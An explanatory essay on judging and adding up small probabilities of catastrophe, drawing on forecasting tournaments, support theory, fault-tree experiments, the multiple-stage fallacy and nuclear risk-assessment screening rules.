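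*Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events and the contingent recency effect* describes this contrast, separating probability judgments from repeated choices. People tend to overestimate the chance of a rare event when they judge it, but when they choose repeatedly from experience, they act as if the chance were lower than it is. One reason is that they rely on small samples. If someone goes by her last 20 experiences, there is an 82% chance that none of them included an event that happens 1% of the time. Judgments and choices can also move in opposite directions. In a field study, right after a suicide bombing, people thought the risk of another had fallen, but they behaved more cautiously.

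Surveys that ask for very small probabilities sometimes get answers of zero. Grilo (2024) finds in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that 10 of 161 forecasters gave a probability of exactly zero for extinction through nuclear war by 2100, and 7 of 163 did so for AI. Some of them may have rounded down from a number like one in a billion. That rounding doesn't change the median, but a single zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other answers are, because the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of all n answers.

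Forecasters have also given low probabilities to events that then happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. AI results on three benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, were also better than most forecasters expected. The superforecasters gave these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Automatically raising every small probability to 10% would have given a more accurate forecast for the olympiad than the superforecasters made.

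Multiplying the four probabilities together would greatly exaggerate how unlikely the results were, because the same rapid progress in AI lay behind all four. Anyone who underestimated that progress was bound to be wrong several times. Events with a 2.3% probability should also happen about once in every 43 cases, so the olympiad is weak evidence about people who give a probability of one in a million.

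The institute has scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions so far. Raising every small probability would have worsened forecasters' scores on many of them, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That is partly why a formula that always predicted no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters. In climate technology, forecasters expected too much change. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

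Overall, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the public. Accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to people's views on extinction. So the scores give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1% to the experts' 6%. They also don't show that either number is about right, since a person can forecast the price of hydrogen well and still have no idea whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

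### Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for his work on extreme events, has argued with several co-authors that better forecasters can't close this gap. Forecasting contests mostly ask whether something will happen by a certain date. But a few huge wars and pandemics cause most of the harm, so the size of an event matters far more than whether one occurs. A forecaster might correctly give 5% to a pandemic that kills at least a million people, and be no help in judging whether it would kill two million or two hundred million. Those extreme cases are also so rare that nobody can build a record of judging them. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that societies should take strong precautions against dangers that could spread through the whole system, instead of relying on anyone's estimate of their probability.

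Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, and his colleagues replied that the two approaches are complementary. Superforecasters try to predict as many real events as they can with few false alarms. Taleb accepts many false alarms to make sure that nobody misses a threat to the whole system. But he can't say that a precaution is worth taking without some idea, even an unspoken one, of how likely the danger is. Tetlock and his colleagues concede that it's unclear how much their training methods improve judgements of rare and extreme events.

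Tetlock seems right that the judgement can't be avoided. The assessor has 20 scenarios, and if each calls for an expensive precaution, somebody has to decide which to pay for first. But Taleb's criticism of the evidence still holds. A good record on questions with answers between 5% and 95% is little evidence that someone can tell one in 100,000 from one in 100 million. This is true of both alarming and reassuring estimates, so the criticism doesn't support a floor of 0.5% either.

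Morris describes a version of the precautionary argument that does lead to a floor. In this version, if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. A commenter answered that people are probably much more likely to write 0.001% when they should write 0.000001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001%. If so, the rule adds caution to numbers that are already too high. It would still be far milder than the assessor's floor, since seventeen scenarios at 0.001% add up to 0.017%.

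The institute plans to test whether forecasters can make these distinctions. It will check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities.

### How to ask

Until there is better evidence, anyone asking a group for small probabilities can at least avoid questions that limit or steer the answers, starting with the response scale. A form that takes only whole percentages allows no answer between zero and 1%, while an open "1 in X" box does. A logarithmic scale, with equally spaced marks at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on, makes it as easy to move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 as from 10% to 1%. But the scale needs endpoints, and people may be drawn to those or to the middle. If it runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in a trillion, the midpoint is about 1 in 3 million. A researcher can test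 for this effect by giving different people different ranges and checking whether their answers shift with the range.

Comparison events can help people who have no feeling for small numbers. Karger demonstrated this on Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that fatal stings are probably more common and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised her estimate, so examples don't only push numbers down. But this was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether the method helps on average.

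The list of comparison events should include some that are clearly more likely than the risk being estimated and some that are clearly less likely. A respondent can then place the risk between two events instead of picking the lowest. It's worth giving different lists to randomly chosen groups, because if their answers change with the lowest event on the list, the researcher has learned only that respondents consider the risk very low.

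The comparisons should also use the same time period. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give the annual risk of dying in a flood in the United States as 1 in 8 million. Over an 80-year life, that comes to about 1 in 100,000, three times the lifetime risk of 1 in 300,000 for lightning. Comparing the annual flood figure with the lifetime lightning figure would make floods look much safer than lightning.

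Practice questions with known answers, like the one about stings, let people find out how far off they tend to be. Nobody could check a one-in-a-million forecast by waiting for the event, but the death rate from stings is already on record. Karger pointed out that the method is limited because extinction caused by AI, unlike death by lightning, has no base rate. He suggested working up to the hard cases through intermediate ones, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now.

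It is difficult to pay people for accuracy when the answer comes in 2100. The institute's alternative is to pay them for predicting what skilled forecasters will say. An experiment on short-run questions divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500. One group received no reward for accuracy, one earned money for being close to the truth, and one earned money for matching superforecasters. The two groups with rewards did about equally well, and both did better than the group with no reward. But this method can distort answers about tiny probabilities, because if the superforecasters never go below 0.5%, a person who privately believes the chance is one in a million earns more by writing 0.5%.

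Finally, researchers can ask the same question twice, some weeks apart and mixed in with others so that people don't simply repeat a remembered answer. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, with 1,147 people over seven surveys. Each person answered two sets of questions in the first survey and again in the fifth, but in a different format each time. This is a good way to study formats, but a researcher who wants to measure noise alone should keep the format the same for some of the group.

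The assessor can check by herself whether her estimates are stable. Suppose she estimates her 17 scenarios in March and again in May without looking at the old numbers. If the ones she put at 1% are mostly still near 1%, and the ones at 0.01% are still near 0.01%, she at least has stable opinions about them. If the order has completely changed, the differences between her estimates were noise, and she would do better to make a single estimate for all 17 together.

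## Adding up the scenarios

After assigning a probability to each scenario, an assessor has to combine them into a total. A large total isn't suspicious just because its parts are small. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists yearly deaths in a population of 205 million Americans. Falls killed 17,425 people, or about 1 in 12,000, while fire and drowning each killed about 1 in 28,000. Apart from traffic accidents, no single kind of accident reached 1 in 10,000. But accidents of all kinds killed 112,750 people, or about 1 in 1,800. Anyone who dismissed each kind as too rare to matter would have overlooked most of the deaths outside traffic.

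These numbers add up correctly because they are counts of actual deaths, and each death belongs to only one accident. An assessor adding up possible catastrophes can't assume that the figures come from counts or that the scenarios don't overlap.

### Exclusive, independent and overlapping scenarios

The assessor's total of 12.5% assumes that no two of her 20 scenarios can both happen. If they are independent instead, so that one of them happening makes the others no more or less likely, the total is

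1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

because she escapes the catastrophe only if every scenario fails to happen. For her list this comes to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99² × 0.995¹⁷, or 11.8%. The answers are close because independent rare events seldom coincide. Two scenarios at 0.5% each will both happen about once in 40,000 cases. If independent scenarios have a plain sum of S, the sum is too high by at most S²/2, which here is 0.8 percentage points. The difference becomes important only when the total is large. With Ed's floor of 5%, 20 independent scenarios give a total of 64% instead of 100%.

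Dependence between scenarios can make a much bigger difference. Suppose the assessor's largest scenario, at 2%, is a world war, and the other 19 disasters can happen only during that war. Then the total risk is 2%, because no catastrophe can happen without the war.

| How the 20 scenarios are related | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 12.5% |
| Independent | 11.8% |
| The smaller 19 happen only when the largest does | 2% |

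The total risk always lies between the largest single probability and the plain sum. The sum is really the expected number of scenarios that will happen, so

total risk = sum of the probabilities ÷ average number of scenarios that happen if any do

When no two scenarios can happen together, the divisor is 1. In the war example it is 6.25, and 12.5% divided by 6.25 is 2%.

For two overlapping scenarios, the exact rule is

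P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

An engineer might estimate a 0.7% chance that her dam fails during a flood and a 0.4% chance that it fails with its gates jammed. If the chance that it fails during a flood with its gates jammed is 0.3%, the chance of either is 0.8%, because the plain sum of 1.1% counts the 0.3% twice. With three scenarios, she adds the three probabilities, subtracts the overlap of each pair, and adds back the probability that all three happen. This method, called inclusion-exclusion, quickly becomes impractical, because the full formula for 20 scenarios has over a million terms.

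Stopping after the pairs gives a lower bound on the total, but even that requires 190 probabilities that nobody is likely to have evidence about. If the assessor refused to write zero for any pair and gave each 0.01%, she would subtract 1.9 percentage points, again without evidence, from a sum that the same habit had inflated.

### Common causes

Engineers worry about common causes because one such cause can defeat several safeguards at once. Slovic and his co-authors give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the cables controlling them ran too close together.

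Suppose each of five cooling systems has a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all five will fail about once in 10 billion cases, and at least one will fail 4.9% of the time. If they always fail together, both probabilities are 1%. A common cause therefore makes it far more likely that all five fail, but less likely that at least one does. Any one scenario on the assessor's list is enough for a catastrophe, so common causes lower her total, provided the individual probabilities stay the same. But if she discovers a common cause that she had left out of her estimates, she may have to raise several of them.

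It is usually easiest to estimate the common cause first. Suppose a great-power war has a probability of 2%, and ten scenarios each have a 50% chance of happening in such a war and no chance otherwise. Each scenario then has a probability of 1%, and the plain sum is 10%. If the scenarios are independent once the war has begun, the total risk is

2% × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 2%

If the probability of a war is 2%, the combined probability of disasters that could happen only in a war can't exceed 2%, however many are listed. Likewise, if several scenarios depend on the same uncertain assumption, as the assessor's 17 did, their combined probability can't exceed the probability that the assumption is true.

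### Which number to add

An assessor may be unsure of a scenario's probability. For instance, the chance that a dam fails may depend on the strength of foundations she can't inspect. Suppose her median is 0.1%, meaning she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be above or below that, and she is 90% sure the chance lies between 0.01% and 1%. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fits these numbers. It is a natural choice for a probability calculated by multiplying several uncertain numbers because, as titotal notes, such products tend towards a lognormal distribution.

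The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ is the spread of the bell curve in natural logarithms. In this example σ is ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40, so the mean is 2.66 times the median, or about 0.27%. For 20 scenarios like this one, the medians would add up to 2% and the means to 5.3%.

She should add the means. If 1,000 dams had chances of failing that followed this distribution, between two and three would fail on average, rather than one, and the weakest 5% would account for about 40% of the failures. Someone who doesn't know which of these dams she is looking at should give it a 0.27% chance of failing.

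The sum of the means is also an upper bound on the total risk, even if the scenarios depend on each other. Whatever the true chances are, the total risk can't exceed their sum, so its average can't exceed the average of that sum, which is the sum of the means. The total risk can be above or below the sum of the medians, which is 2% here. It is 5.2% if the 20 scenarios are independent and learning about one wouldn't change her estimates of the others, but only 0.27% if all 20 always happen together.

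But the mean depends heavily on the top of the range, which may be the part she knows least about. Suppose she keeps the median at 0.1% but widens the 90% range to run from 0.001% to 10%, because the old range seemed too confident. After she caps the small part of the curve above 100% at 100%, the mean is about 2.5%, nearly ten times what it was before. Twenty such scenarios would add up to about 51%. Widening the range by the same factor in both directions has raised her total much as a floor would.

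Some evidence suggests that people should widen their ranges. In the studies that Slovic and his co-authors review, 20% to 50% of true values fell outside the ranges that people thought were 98% likely to contain them. But the assessor can't determine from a general tendency towards narrow ranges how far to extend the upper end of this one. She can ask what would have to be true of the dam for its chance of failure to be 10%, and how likely that is.

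### The dispute over geometric means

*Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay entered for a forecasting prize, shows how much the choice of average can matter. The author combined survey answers about the steps leading to an AI catastrophe into a distribution of possible risks. It gave a 33.2% chance of living in a world where the risk is below 1% and a 7.6% chance of living in one where it is above 35%. He summarized the distribution by the geometric mean of the odds, which was about 1.6%. The ordinary mean was 9.65%.

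One critic objected with an example in which someone flips a fair coin to choose between a coin that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the chosen coin lands heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%. The result for tails is also 9.9%, so the two don't add up to 100%. The author answered that he had taken the geometric mean of the odds, which does give 50% for these coins.

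The critic then described a bet whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, so it is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%. The ordinary mean is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, so a person who relied on it would turn the bet down.

Other commenters defended the geometric mean of odds as a good default for pooling forecasts from equally skilled people, and the author said he cared more about the whole distribution than about any single average. Much of the disagreement seems to be about where the spread comes from. When the numbers describe different ways the world might be, as with the coins, the ordinary mean is correct. When they are several people's estimates of the same probability, and each is as likely to be ten times too high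 as ten times too low, a geometric mean can cancel the errors. The essay's distribution came from survey answers, so its spread probably includes both kinds, and neither 1.6% nor 9.65% is clearly right. An assessor adding up her own scenarios should still use ordinary means, after removing any spread she thinks is only noise.

### Why a list raises the total

The rules so far take the probabilities as given, but the way someone divides up a question also affects the answers. Unpacking means replacing one description of an event by a list of the ways it could happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory of its effects in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and the judgement depends on how much support each description brings to mind:

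judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

A list of specific possibilities has at least as much support as the general description it replaces, and at most the sum of the support its parts have separately. Suppose an analyst gives "the dam fails" 1 unit of support and "the dam holds" 99, so she judges failure to be 1% likely. Then a colleague mentions floods, earthquakes, erosion and sabotage, each of which the analyst would give 0.7 units if she considered it alone. The support for failure is now between 1 and 2.8 units, and the judged probability is between 1% and 2.75%, although she has learned nothing new about the dam.

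In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities, got 69%, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

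In another test, 52 doctors at Tel Aviv University read about a man in hospital with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of only one of these outcomes:

- dying in hospital: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
- living for between one and ten years: 55%
- living for more than ten years: 69%

Exactly one of these has to happen, but the average answers add up to 164%, and every group's figure was higher than the one in the medical literature. The researchers also gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto, asking half about death in hospital and half about survival. The answers were 21% and 78%, which add up to 99%. So people exaggerate a specific possibility when the alternative is a vague "anything else", but not when both possibilities are specific.

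An assessor who considers her scenarios one at a time is in the same position as the Tel Aviv doctors. The doctors were judging probabilities of tens of percent, so their results don't show how large the effect would be for a one-in-a-million scenario. Part of the effect may arise because people take the question itself as a hint that the outcome is fairly likely. This can't explain all of it, because the doctors knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes. But readers of a risk list may well take a scenario's inclusion as a similar hint.

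Karmarkar (2022) cites similar effects of listing causes in judgements about financial audits, product failures and trials. But Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people sometimes judge the whole event less likely if the list names unusual examples. That won't help an assessor who gives every unusual example its own floor and adds up the floors.

### The pull towards equal shares

A person who knows nothing about several possibilities may start by dividing the probability equally among them. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's estimates are biased towards this equal division. They suggest that people typically start with it and then adjust too little for what they know.

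The probability someone gives each possibility depends on how she divides them up. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier study, gives the example of asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week. Someone may start from 1/2 if she thinks of two possibilities, hotter or not, but from 1/7 if she thinks of seven days that could each be the hottest. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same dependence when people stated a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

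A small bias of this kind can greatly inflate a rare risk. Suppose an assessor's evidence supports a 1% chance of catastrophe, but her estimates give 90% weight to the evidence and 10% weight to an equal split among the scenarios. The table shows her total probability of catastrophe for three ways of dividing the same future into scenarios.

| Possibilities in front of her | Equal share for catastrophe | Her total |
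|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 1/2 | 5.9% |
| 20 kinds of catastrophe, no catastrophe | 20/21 | 10.4% |
| Catastrophe, 20 ways of avoiding it | 1/21 | 1.4% |

The 10% weight is only an illustration. The last row suggests that unpacking the good outcomes as well is an easy remedy. Redelmeier and his co-authors similarly recommend that doctors unpack broad categories and compare possibilities described in equal detail. For the dam, "no failure" could be split into outcomes such as "the gates open in time" and "the flood stays below the top".

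### What people don't notice is missing

Lists can also make a total too low. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to show the ways a system can fail. Their full tree for a car that won't start had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. Some saw a tree with three of the six main branches missing, and the instructions warned that the remaining branches probably didn't cover everything.

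If the students had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its whole share into "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who, and what was missing | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have been | What they gave "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
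| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and his co-authors say the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the lost share into "other", compared with 16% for the students, although there were only 29 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about a subject had a smaller bias but didn't fully correct for the gaps.

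J. Edward Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested why this happens. They found that the missing causes don't come to mind easily, and that people may also be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and so count it under one they can see.

*Fault trees* (1978) also reports that people judged a branch to be more important when the tree showed it as two branches. Adding detail to the tree made only a small difference, however, so a longer list doesn't always produce a much higher estimate.

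Unpacking can therefore correct a total or inflate it. Suppose an engineer thinks her dam has a 1% chance of failing, from floods and earthquakes, and a colleague reminds her that water can also erode a dam from the inside. If similar dams fail that way 0.4% of the time, raising her total to 1.4% corrects an omission. Suppose the colleague instead suggests dividing "flood", at 0.7%, into spring floods and autumn floods. If she gives each 0.5% because she never goes lower, the total rises by 0.3 points for no good reason. The Stanford doctors' higher number for "none of the above" may well have been a correction, since appendicitis is an obvious possibility when someone has pain in that part of the abdomen. But the answers that added up to 164% must have been inflated, because the total can't exceed 100%.

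### Multiplying too many steps

The opposite error can happen inside a single scenario. Many scenarios need several things to go wrong, and an assessor can multiply their probabilities if each one takes the earlier steps as given:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates a general mistake with Nate Silver's 2% estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the nomination, which Silver got by multiplying six stages at 50% each. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had already got through four of the stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. That implied roughly 90% for one stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident in August 2015.

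Yudkowsky blames a combination of errors. People forget to assume that the earlier stages have already happened, or they assume it but don't adjust their estimates as much as they would if they saw it happen. They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they treat some steps as necessary when they aren't. And they prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so anyone who wants to make an event look unlikely only has to list more stages.

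Yudkowsky concedes that a low advance probability for Trump might not have been crazy, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* agrees. Silver raised his figure to 5% in September and to 12% or 13% by early January, according to a passage quoted in Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016). In his review of the mistake, quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate at the start. Six stages at 70% each give 11.8%, so errors of only 20 percentage points per stage would explain most of the gap.

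Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who estimated the odds that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work by multiplying the chances of avoiding about 30 possible failures. Kaufman replied that each probability already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. He had left out alternative routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest, and he wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A reader answered that estimating probabilities on that assumption is harder than it sounds. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make later failures less likely.

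Kaufman is right that multiplying the probabilities isn't itself a fallacy. An outcome that needs six unlikely things is less likely than one that needs only two of them, and titotal points out that a forecaster who ignored the stages of a primary would have overrated earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain. The method goes wrong when people avoid numbers close to 1. If an assessor never goes above 95%, then 20 steps that are each 99.9% certain get a combined probability of 36% instead of 98%. As the post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out, this ceiling makes the chain look too unlikely, just as a floor makes a list of scenarios look too likely. The post adds that people rarely write down the inflated sum and more often just say that there are many ways for something to happen.

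An assessor who assigns a middling probability to every step can reach almost any total. If she lists 20 mutually exclusive scenarios with five steps each and gives every step 50%, each scenario has a probability of 3.1% and the total is 62.5%. If she splits every step in two and gives each half 50%, the total falls to 2%.

### Checking the sum against a separate total

The assessor should first define the scenarios so that no two of them can both count, for example by assigning each possible catastrophe to whichever scenario causes it first. If a flood bursts a dam in March, an earthquake that would have burst it in June doesn't count. The scenarios' probabilities then add up to exactly the total probability of a catastrophe. They don't show how much safer the dam would be without floods, since the earthquake might still destroy it. When several scenarios have a common cause, she can list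 that cause as one entry and estimate the chance that it leads to any of them.

She then adds a single entry for everything she hasn't listed. The fault-tree experiments suggest that her first estimate of its probability may be too low, so she should check how often past accidents in the field had causes that earlier lists left out. The entry should cover the same period and size of disaster as the others. It can also include the 17 scenarios she knows nothing about, so she doesn't have to give each one a minimum probability.

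She also needs an estimate of the total that doesn't come from the list, such as a base rate for the whole class of disasters. Ideally, she should make this estimate before writing the list, or get it from a colleague who hasn't seen the list. In a further experiment by Fischhoff and his co-authors, people who saw the incomplete tree gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start, so the list had affected their estimate of the total as well.

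Suppose the assessor's original list gives 12.5%, and a colleague's estimate from past disasters is 5%. If she trusts the 5%, she should keep the 4% from the three scenarios with evidence and leave 1% for everything else. Multiplying every number on the list by 0.4 would also give 5%, but it would lower her best-supported scenario from 2% to 0.8% even though nobody has found anything wrong with the evidence for it. If the colleague's figure were 1%, cutting the floors wouldn't be enough. She would have to recheck the evidence for the three scenarios, and the colleague would have to check whether the past record covers new dangers.

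Sometimes a separate estimate of the total risk is higher than the sum of the scenarios. Slovic and his co-authors wrote in 1980 that about 1 in 300 dams fails when its reservoir first fills, and that engineers typically didn't calculate the probability for new dams at all. An engineer whose scenarios for a new dam add up to 1 in 10,000 should therefore suspect that her list is missing something, unless she can say why this dam is more than 30 times safer than the ones on record. The comparison is useful because the 1 in 300 figure comes from a count of real dams. If the separate figure is 10% only because a colleague thinks no such risk could be lower, it is another floor, and she shouldn't raise her total to match it.

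## Dropping scenarios below a cutoff

An assessor who doesn't want her 17 unsupported scenarios to inflate the total could leave them out. Engineers routinely leave out small contributors to a risk, and some philosophers think people should ignore very small probabilities when making decisions. Both approaches use a cutoff, a probability below which a scenario is ignored. A cutoff can cause as much trouble as a floor, because it can remove a large risk that someone has divided into scenarios that each fall below the cutoff.

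### Screening at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers study serious accidents with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of how equipment failures, human errors and outside events could combine to cause one. Its main result is usually the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage the reactor's fuel. A model that included every conceivable accident would be unmanageable. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain when plant operators may leave something out. Their guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855).

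Some omissions need no calculation, such as avalanches at a plant in the middle of a desert. For others, the analyst compares an estimate with a threshold. The guide gives these examples for an initiating event, meaning the fault or outside event that starts an accident:

| Mean frequency per reactor-year | Compared with the core damage frequency from internal events | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
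| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10% of it | The core stays safe unless at least two trains of safety equipment also fail independently |
| Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 1% of it | The event doesn't damage the core directly, or breach or bypass the containment |
| Below 10⁻⁸ | No condition | No condition |

An event in the top row damages the core only if both trains also fail. If the event happens once in a million years and each train fails 1% of the time, it damages the core about once in 10 billion years. Events that lead directly to disaster must be rarer than those in the top row before an analyst may drop them.

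For an outside hazard such as flooding, the analyst can start with the extreme flood the plant's designers planned for. If a demonstrably conservative calculation puts the core damage frequency from that flood below 10⁻⁶ per year, she may be able to drop flooding altogether. But she must first check smaller floods, because a hundred-year flood does less damage but comes much more often.

Fixed thresholds can also be too loose for a very safe plant. The NRC's *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, a regulatory guide to the same kind of model, notes that some new designs have a core damage frequency from internal events below 10⁻⁶ per year, so analysts may need to adjust the screening value. At such a plant, omitting an accident that damages the core once in a million years would leave out more risk than all the modeled internal events contribute together.

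### Keeping the omissions small together

A thousand negligible omissions may add up to a serious one, so Drouin and colleagues also limit their total. An accident sequence is a chain of failures that leads from an initiating event to core damage. Each sequence that an analyst drops should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its hazard, and all the dropped sequences together should contribute less than 5%. These limits match the 2009 standard of two engineering societies, ASME and ANS. It counts a sequence as significant if it contributes more than 1% by itself, or if it is among the largest sequences that together make up 95%. (A newer edition, ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), has since appeared.)

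The 5% cumulative limit takes precedence over the 1% individual limit. Suppose one sequence contributes 8% of the core damage frequency, and an analyst splits it into 16 variants of 0.5% each, one for each valve that could fail. Each variant falls below the 1% limit, but dropping all 16 would exceed the 5% limit. The analyst then has to lower the individual limit, and at 0.4% she would keep all 16. Drouin and colleagues include the cumulative limit to stop people from splitting sequences until the pieces are small enough to drop.

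How an analyst divides accidents into sequences still makes some difference. She must keep a sequence that contributes 3% of the total, but if she splits it into six smaller ones, she can drop them all, provided she has dropped little else. Because of the cumulative limit, such choices lower the total by less than 5%.

Software raises the same problem on a larger scale. It lists the cut sets, which are the minimal combinations of failures that would damage the core. A big model can produce more than a million of them, so to save time the software discards those below a truncation limit, such as 10⁻¹² per year. One combination that rare is negligible, but a million just under the limit would contribute almost 10⁻⁶ per year, or almost 10% of the total for a plant with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year.

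The NRC therefore wants analysts to choose a limit low enough that lowering it further barely changes the results. If the model gives 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ at one limit, 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ at a limit ten times lower and 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ after another tenfold reduction, the analyst can reasonably stop. The test works when the probabilities of rarer combinations shrink faster than the number of combinations grows. An assessor with a probability floor would never pass it, because every 17 more unsupported scenarios would add another 8.5 percentage points to her total.

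Even when the total risk estimate is stable, the cutoff can distort importance measures, which engineers use to show how much each component matters to the risk. A valve that appears only in discarded combinations will seem not to matter. In *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, Čepin proposes stricter requirements for the cutoff, which reduced the relative errors in some examples by more than a factor of ten.

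An omission may also stop being harmless when circumstances change. For example, an analyst may have dropped tornadoes because barriers protect the plant from flying debris. Drouin and colleagues point out that this reasoning may fail when workers temporarily move a barrier.

### Adding conservative estimates to realistic ones

Analysts often save work by using a conservative estimate, which is deliberately higher than their best one. A bounding estimate goes further and assumes the worst credible case. If a realistic analysis puts the chance of an operator making a mistake at 1%, a conservative one might use 10%, and a bounding one would use 100%.

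A bounding estimate can justify leaving out a scenario, because if the estimate is below the threshold, the real risk must be too. But if the estimate is above the threshold, the analyst has learned little about the size of the risk. She can study it more carefully or keep a number she knows is probably too high.

High estimates of this kind can distort a total. Suppose a realistic analysis of internal failures gives a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and a conservative analysis of fires gives 6 × 10⁻⁵. Fires then seem to account for 75% of the risk. If a realistic analysis of fires would have given 1 × 10⁻⁵, their actual share is a third. The plant may therefore spend money on sprinklers when it needs better pumps.

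Drouin and colleagues say that adding results for different hazards is mathematically correct, but may mask the real contributors to risk because analyses of fires and external hazards can be much more conservative than those of internal failures. They advise operators to report each hazard's result as well as the total, so that decision makers can see where the main conservative assumptions are. If a conservative assumption pushes the total over a limit, the operator can replace that assumption with a more detailed analysis.

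The assessor's 12.5% similarly combines a realistic estimate of 4% with 8.5 points from the 17 scenarios. Those 8.5 points are an upper limit only if she has good reason to think that none of the 17 exceeds 0.5%. If she does, she could report 4% plus at most 8.5 points, which is much more informative than 12.5%.

The nuclear guide also contains a floor. Drouin and colleagues suggest that analysts who want to drop an accident sequence requiring several human errors should put the combined probability of those errors no lower than 10⁻⁵. Three errors with probabilities of 1%, 1% and 0.1% would coincide only once in 10 million cases if they were independent. But the same person may make all three, for instance because he falls ill during the accident. To use a lower number, an analyst has to study how the errors depend on each other. This floor is much easier to defend than the assessor's 0.5%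 because there is a specific reason for it and evidence can override it.

### Ignoring small probabilities in decisions

Engineers leave out small contributors to a risk estimate because the total hardly changes without them. Philosophers have proposed ignoring small probabilities for nearly the opposite reason: including them sometimes determines the whole decision.

Under the standard theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed what became known as the St Petersburg game. In the usual modern version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4), so the total is infinite,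 yet hardly anyone would pay $100 to play.

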